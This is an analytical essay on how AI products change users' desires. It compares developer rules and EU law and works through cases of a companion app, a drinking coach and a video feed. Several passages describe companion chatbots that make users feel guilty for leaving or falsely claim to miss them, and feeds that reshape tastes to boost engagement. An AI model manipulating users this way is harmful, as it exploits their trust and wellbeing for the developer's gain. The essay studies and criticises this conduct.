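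The researcher Nora Ammann treats the method as central. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both kinds. Designers should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. An AI that locked Bob into his initial preferences could fail the second requirement.

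For Ammann, the legitimacy of a preference change depends largely on how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. One person may suspect there is something in jazz he can't yet hear, and go to concerts until he loves it. Another may acquire the same love from a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. They end up with the same taste, but only the first could have changed course. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender kept suggesting it falls in between.

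This avoids the problem with the altered Bob, because his satisfaction doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate. But it doesn't easily account for good changes that nobody can interrupt, such as those from a psilocybin session or a naltrexone injection. Ammann could answer that the patients directed these changes by choosing them in advance, but then legitimacy depends largely on prior consent. Being able to stop also has to be interpreted broadly. Nadia can close her app whenever she likes, but if it tries to make her feel guilty every time she says goodbye, she has less control than she appears to have.

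### What a developer would have to measure

| Proposal | What a developer would need to know | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-reward model | How each version of a user would score each action, and which actions turn one version into another | Worked examples and proofs |
| Recommender inside a trusted range | How preferences would move under a new recommender and under the baseline | A system tested on simulated users |
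| Reflective endorsement | What the person regrets about the whole period, judged on a chosen date | A formula with no method for measuring regret |
| Bounded influence | What the person wants now, and what they would have wanted under the baseline | A formula with no values for the limits |
| Meta-preferences | Which desires people want to have, and which methods of change they accept | A framework and a call for research |
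| Legitimate value change | How far the person directed the change and could have stopped it | A philosophical account |

The hardest thing to estimate is what a particular user would have wanted without the AI. A randomised trial like the British one can estimate an average difference between groups, but it can't show what Nadia would have wanted if she had never downloaded the app. Carroll and colleagues suggest pooling data from many people, on the assumption that those in the same state of mind respond in the same way. That assumption may not hold, since dopamine agonists create an urge to gamble in only some Parkinson's patients, and a model that predicted the average correctly could still be wrong about an individual such as Walter.

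Researchers have come closer to measuring what people think on reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system in which a user comments on examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then generates guesses about which features the user cares about, along with others they might have overlooked, and the user responds. A second language model uses the whole conversation to predict how that user would judge new examples.

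In one study, 21 people decided whether a simulated apple-picker was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system predicted these judgments 9–12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflective conversation. Part of that gain may have come from the conversation influencing participants' judgments, because they judged the test examples after the system had suggested what they might consider. They also judged an agent's behaviour on a single occasion, and nobody asked about their own desires or checked later whether those had changed.

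## Applying the tests to AI products

Companies and lawmakers have already begun setting rules without a formula. Anthropic and OpenAI publish plain-language rules for how their models should treat people who come to rely on them. The European Union has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025 and is now considering rules on addictive design. Several of these rules depend on endorsement, consent or reversibility, though they rarely use those words.

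### What the developers promise

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its assistant to have. Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise how much they use it. Whether it is fine for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse doing so "on reflection". A shopkeeper who needs a working website may be happy never to learn to code, while a student who wants to learn would be badly served by finished answers. Claude can give emotional support, but should also help the person find support elsewhere.

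This is a hypothetical form of the endorsement criterion. Claude has to guess, usually from one conversation, what the user would think if they thought about it carefully. That is easy enough with the shopkeeper. But someone who has talked to Claude every night for a year might now endorse a habit that would have dismayed them at the start, and the phrase "on reflection" doesn't specify which of the two judgments should count.

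The constitution also tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The dean who had Beth brainwashed would fail this test.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has had a section called "Respect real-world ties" since October 2025. It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists further rules for teenagers, including one about encouraging offline relationships. These rules concern the user's life outside the chat, so they could protect a lonely man even if he wholeheartedly approved of relying on ChatGPT.

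Neither document is law. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules lets people notice unfair treatment and question it. Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". To look for breaches, researchers could write hundreds of test conversations in which a user mentions something like cancelling dinner with a friend to keep chatting, and count how often the model encourages it. They would still have to interview real users to find out whether those users endorse their reliance. Both documents mainly govern the model's replies, so a company could follow them and still send users a notification every night at bedtime.

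### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. A regulator would have to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The company need not have intended this.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
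4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that all four conditions must hold for the ban to apply, and that it does not cover lawful persuasion. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

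The article is closest to the consent criterion because it protects informed decisions. The Act's preamble also allows lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent.

But the article concerns decisions, and a system can change what someone wants without impairing any single decision. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he chooses another conspiracy video because he wants to watch it. Harm is also hard to prove. The manipulative replies in the experiment on goodbyes kept people talking for about a minute longer, which is not significant harm. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls these protections "feeble safeguards".

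Children have some further protection. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. But these laws don't fit companion apps neatly. Negreiro and Anaç, writing for the European Parliament's research service in May 2026, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions.

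### The proposed rules on addictive design

The Commission has since proposed two laws that would go further, but neither is in force. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh (2026), *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess the risks before release, and most would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh points out that the harm may not be visible in any one conversation. A companion might tell a lonely child that it missed them and will always be there, which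 seems kind in a single chat but could leave the child less interested in other people after months.

By default, these systems also couldn't reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The exception matters because a chatbot that kept no record of a child's suicidal thoughts between conversations would be dangerous. It is less clear how much the restriction would achieve. Kirk and colleagues report that adults in the British trial found a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations no more engaging or likeable than one without it.

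The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults too. Article 17 would largely require companies to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). A Chinese news report on a draft describes these AI systems as ones that prolong use by simulating a relationship (东方财富网, 2026, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*). The duty would cover any feature that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A regulator could therefore rely on design documents and internal tests, without proving that any particular user's desires had changed.

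An off switch is the simplest form of reversibility. It stops the cause, but it may not restore the user's old desires, and it doesn't help someone who has come to love the streaks. Leaving these features off until the user turns them on would rely on consent instead. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a paper from the digital rights group EDRi, had asked for this. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, reports that the Commission considered but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

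Two other provisions could matter for chatbots. One would ban interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the other would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A company that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye could then break the law even if those users bought nothing. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

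The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. ITIF is right that "addictive" overstates the evidence. But people can want to be rid of a desire without having a disorder, and providing an off switch needs less justification than making a diagnosis. The word "excessive" is a bigger problem because somebody has to decide how much is too much. For adults, the most defensible measure is the limit they set for themselves before they started scrolling.

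| Rule | Closest criterion | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (voluntary) | Endorsement, as Claude estimates it | Test conversations, and interviews with users |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (voluntary) | None directly; it protects users' other relationships | Test conversations with users who are withdrawing from friends |
| AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | Consent, in the sense of an informed decision | A manipulative technique that changed a decision and was likely to cause significant harm |
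| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | None directly; it limits designs likely to create dependence | Design documents, risk assessments and studies that follow children over time |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Reversibility | No usable off switch for a feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use |

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest and can lose her licence if she doesn't. A company that runs a companion app has no comparable duty, and may earn more the longer people stay. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, and to companies having far more power and information than their users. Walter's doctor gained nothing if he said yes to poker, but the company would gain if users said they approved of a change, so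 somebody else should ask them.

Drug makers also have to run trials before they can sell a medicine. A doctor can warn a patient about nausea because researchers counted how many people in the trials felt sick. AI companies don't generally have to find out what their users come to want, and without that information they can't tell a new user which desires might change.

A semaglutide injection contains the same drug every month, while a chatbot adapts its replies to each user and its developer can replace the model overnight. Semaglutide is also prescribed for a stated purpose. But Nadia started using a chatbot to write emails, so neither she nor the company has said whether wanting to talk to it at night is a benefit or a side effect.

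Medicine isn't always so orderly. Drug companies want profits too, and doctors prescribed dopamine agonists for years before anyone measured how often they led to gambling. Software also has a large advantage over drugs because a company can give half its users a different version tomorrow and withdraw it by evening. Companies could use the methods they use to find which replies keep people talking to find which ones people later regret.

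The two also differ in how much consent they need. Nobody may inject a capable adult without permission, but friends, novelists and advertisers routinely change what people want without asking. Requiring signed consent before every reply that might change someone's mind would be absurd. Consent becomes important when a company tries to create a lasting desire, or learns that its product is creating one and doesn't stop.

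### A companion app built to be missed

Suppose Gwen moves to a new town and downloads a companion app because she wants company in the evenings. Its developers have found that people come back more often if the character seems to have missed them, so every night the character tells her how long the day felt without her. After three months, she uses the app every evening.

Gwen wanted company from the start. Now she wants this character in particular, and she feels uneasy when she stays out late. Some of the unease may come from believing that the character is waiting for her, so a friend could correct that belief and see whether the unease goes away. She should rate how much she enjoys the character separately from how much she wants it, since people can want something more while enjoying it less, as in the British trial.

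The user agreed to talk to a character, but nobody told her that the developers had chosen its greetings to make her miss it. That desire was imposed because she had not agreed to it, just as the Parkinson's patient had not agreed to gambling by agreeing to treatment.

Nobody has threatened her in Wertheimer's sense, because deleting the app would leave her no worse off than she ought to be. But she may feel that leaving would hurt somebody. Alex stayed in the hospital because of what he believed about the bench, though the psychiatrist hadn't meant him to believe it. Gwen's developers, by contrast, benefit from her belief and have done a good deal to encourage it.

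The only answer on record is her current one, that the app is the best part of her day. Nobody asked what she wanted before she downloaded it, though she might have said that she hoped to make friends in town. Nobody knows what she would say after a month without it.

Her approval may well come from real comfort. To find out, someone could ask whether she would like the app as much if the character were just as warm but never claimed to have missed her. She could try that version for two weeks. If she stopped opening it, the greetings were probably a large part of why she used it, though she might also enjoy them the way people enjoy a sentimental film.

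She can delete the app in seconds, but she would lose the character and their conversations, which makes leaving harder than it needs to be. A pause button that kept both and stopped all messages would be a better option.

The change is imposed, and we don't know whether Gwen endorses it. Even if she did, the greetings would be objectionable as long as they work by making her believe something false. Television viewers know what a cliffhanger is for, and they aren't told that a series suffers when they switch it off, so it would be a weak defence for the developers to say that television writers also want people to miss their programmes. If Gwen knew why the character greeted her that way and chose to keep the greetings, they would be much less objectionable.

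A trial could randomly assign new users to a character with the greetings or to the same character without them. It would have to run for months, include people who quit, and measure how often each group saw friends. Without such evidence, a regulator would struggle to show the significant harm that Article 5 requires.

### A coach that helps someone drink less

Callum drinks most nights and wishes he didn't want to. One Sunday morning, sober and rested, he sets up a coaching app. He asks it to message him at six every evening, when he starts thinking about beer, and to talk him through the next hour. The app mostly uses motivational interviewing. Four months later his craving has fallen from 8 out of 10 to 4, and he drinks two nights a week.

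Unlike Gwen's case, his has a named target and a record from before the change. The record should also cover things he didn't ask to lose. If he stopped seeing his brother because they always met in the pub, his craving score would still look like a success.

Callum consented to a change in his desire for alcohol, but not to a growing desire for the coach or a new interest in the alcohol-free beer that one of the company's partners sells. If the coach recommended that beer because the company earned a commission, it would also break Miller and Rollnick's rule against selling.

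Someone should also ask who suggested the app. It might have been his own idea, or his wife might have said she would leave unless he used it. If his employer pays for it and can see his scores, he may not feel free to stop or to report a bad week.

His answers differ by the day. On Sunday he tells the coach to keep pressing him whatever he says. On Friday, on the way to a party, he tells it to shut up, and the following Sunday he is embarrassed and glad that it tried. A doctor can't use a self-binding directive to overrule a capable adult, and an app is even less able to judge whether he is capable, so Sunday's instruction doesn't justify ignoring him on Friday. The app could show him once what he wrote on Sunday, and then go quiet when he asks.

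The coach may have influenced his approval, since it has spent four months drawing out his own reasons for drinking less. But his approval seems to depend on the results. He says he sleeps better and has stopped arguing with his wife, and that he'd think again if he were just as miserable sober.

The way out is hard to judge here, because Callum wants to leave the coach without getting his old craving back. If he pays by the month, the company has a reason to prevent this, since he would stop paying once he recovered. A good coach would send fewer messages as he improved, and its makers would judge it by how people were doing six months after they stopped using it.

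Callum chose this change and probably endorses it, which counts in the change's favour. But the coach may have contributed less than it seems, because many people who seek help cut down without an effective treatment, as the placebo group did in Copenhagen. A randomised trial would need to compare the coach with an ordinary drinking diary, follow people after both had ended, and check for medical harm. Someone who drinks heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so the coach should refer them to a doctor before encouraging them to stop.

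### A feed that gradually changes taste

Leo used to love long, slow films. Two years ago he started watching short videos on his way to work, and the feed learned that he rarely skipped clips of people restoring old watches. He now watches an hour of clips a day and gets bored twenty minutes into a film.

Nobody recorded what he wanted two years ago. His viewing history shows only what he chose from what the feed offered him. He may also be more tired or have less time than he used to. A better test would measure what he wants away from the feed, for example by offering him a choice between a cinema ticket and something else he likes.

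When Leo accepted "personalised recommendations", he learned that the feed would use his tastes to choose videos, but not that it might change those tastes. Nobody pressed him very hard to use the feed, although the next clip starts automatically and his colleagues talk mostly about the videos at lunch.

He now says that films are too slow and that he doesn't miss them. This could be sour grapes, or he might have learned to love a craft he had never heard of, as people learn to love jazz. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that choosing something changes people's preferences most when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. This suggests that a feed could change a casual interest in films more easily than a lifelong one, and could have even more effect on a teenager who hasn't decided what he likes.

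Leo can test this because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. He could switch to that version for six weeks and then watch a film he once loved. If he enjoys it, he may decide to go back to the old feed less often. If he doesn't, he still won't know whether the feed changed him permanently or he has just outgrown the film.

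This change was imposed under the strict definition, since Leo never consented to it. But most of his tastes were imposed in the same sense, including the love of slow films he got from his father, so the label doesn't show that anyone wronged him. There isn't enough evidence to judge whether the change was bad. The company would deserve a harsher judgment if its own tests had shown that the feed was reducing people's patience for anything longer than a minute, and it had kept the feed unchanged because advertisers paid more.

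To settle the question, researchers would need to give similar people different feeds for a year or more and measure their tastes outside the app. Platforms could do this easily, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### What consent to AI influence would need

Gwen and Leo both agreed to something without learning what it might do to them. For products that are likely to create lasting desires, valid consent would need at least the following:

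- The company names the desires that may change, including the desire for the product itself. Gwen's app could tell her, before the first conversation, that many people come to miss the character and that some of them go out less. It could say this honestly only if someone had checked, and if nobody has, it should tell her that instead.
- People can agree to one kind of influence and refuse another. Callum could allow the coach to work on his drinking and forbid it to try to keep him subscribed.
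- The company asks again when the product or its role changes. Nadia's agreement to help with emails doesn't cover late-night conversation, and it would also be out of date if the company replaced the model with a much friendlier one.
- The person takes a planned break, much like the trial period for semaglutide, and answers the same questions before it, at the end of it and a month after going back.

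Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form their preferences when they are asked about them, so the wording of those questions can change the answers. A company whose app asked Gwen whether she was ready to "abandon" her companion would get the answer it wanted. The questions should therefore stay the same each time, and someone other than the company should write them.

A break also works better for some products than others. Callum might relapse if his coach were unavailable for a fortnight, so he could test a week with fewer messages first. Nadia's chatbot could stay available for work but block late-night conversation, which would show her what she misses while still letting her use it for emails.

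### Consent fatigue

One objection is that people would click "agree" without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will end up like cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people's annoyance became an argument for weakening privacy law. Answering four questions for every app would be much more annoying.

It is best to ask users less often. If features designed to prolong use were off by default, most people would never need to be asked about them, and anyone who wanted streaks could turn them on. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured this, though people who answer such consultations are hardly typical. Other practices, such as a chatbot pretending to be hurt when a user leaves, should be banned, because no one should have to read a notice to avoid them.

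People may reasonably want the few remaining products, such as AI companions and coaches, because those products change desires. A serious conversation at the start is less of a burden there, since people already answer dozens of questions when they join a dating site. It will probably put off some customers, as companies will complain, but those may be the people who would have refused the product if they had understood it.

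### Children

Consent protects children poorly because they often can't judge how a relationship might change them, and their parents may not know enough to decide for them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Among the children that age who used these tools, 14% confided in them.

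Comparing earlier and later answers is also less useful for children, because their desires are supposed to change. What a 12-year-old wanted at ten is a weak standard for judging what she wants now. The KIDS Act sensibly puts the duty on the company's design rather than relying on a child's permission. But, as Roeingh notes, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A rule strict enough for the younger child might stop the older one from getting harmless comfort.

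### Changes too gradual to notice

Leo's taste changed so slowly that there was never an obvious time to ask him about it. Suppose he had rated his interest in films every month, and the rating had started at 80 out of 100 and fallen by two points a month. If the app had been set to warn him when his rating dropped ten points from the previous month, it would never have done so, even though his interest would have fallen to 32 after two years. If it had compared each rating with the first one instead, it would have warned him in the fifth month.

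After a warning of this kind, Leo could look at his first answer and decide whether he minds having changed. He couldn't learn from the warning why he changed, and even a comparison with similar people who never used the feed would show only the feed's average effect.

Keeping that answer creates its own risk, because a list of what someone longs for, and which of those longings they wish they didn't have, would be very useful to anyone who wanted to sell them something. Leo should keep it on his own phone, where the company that runs the feed can't read it.
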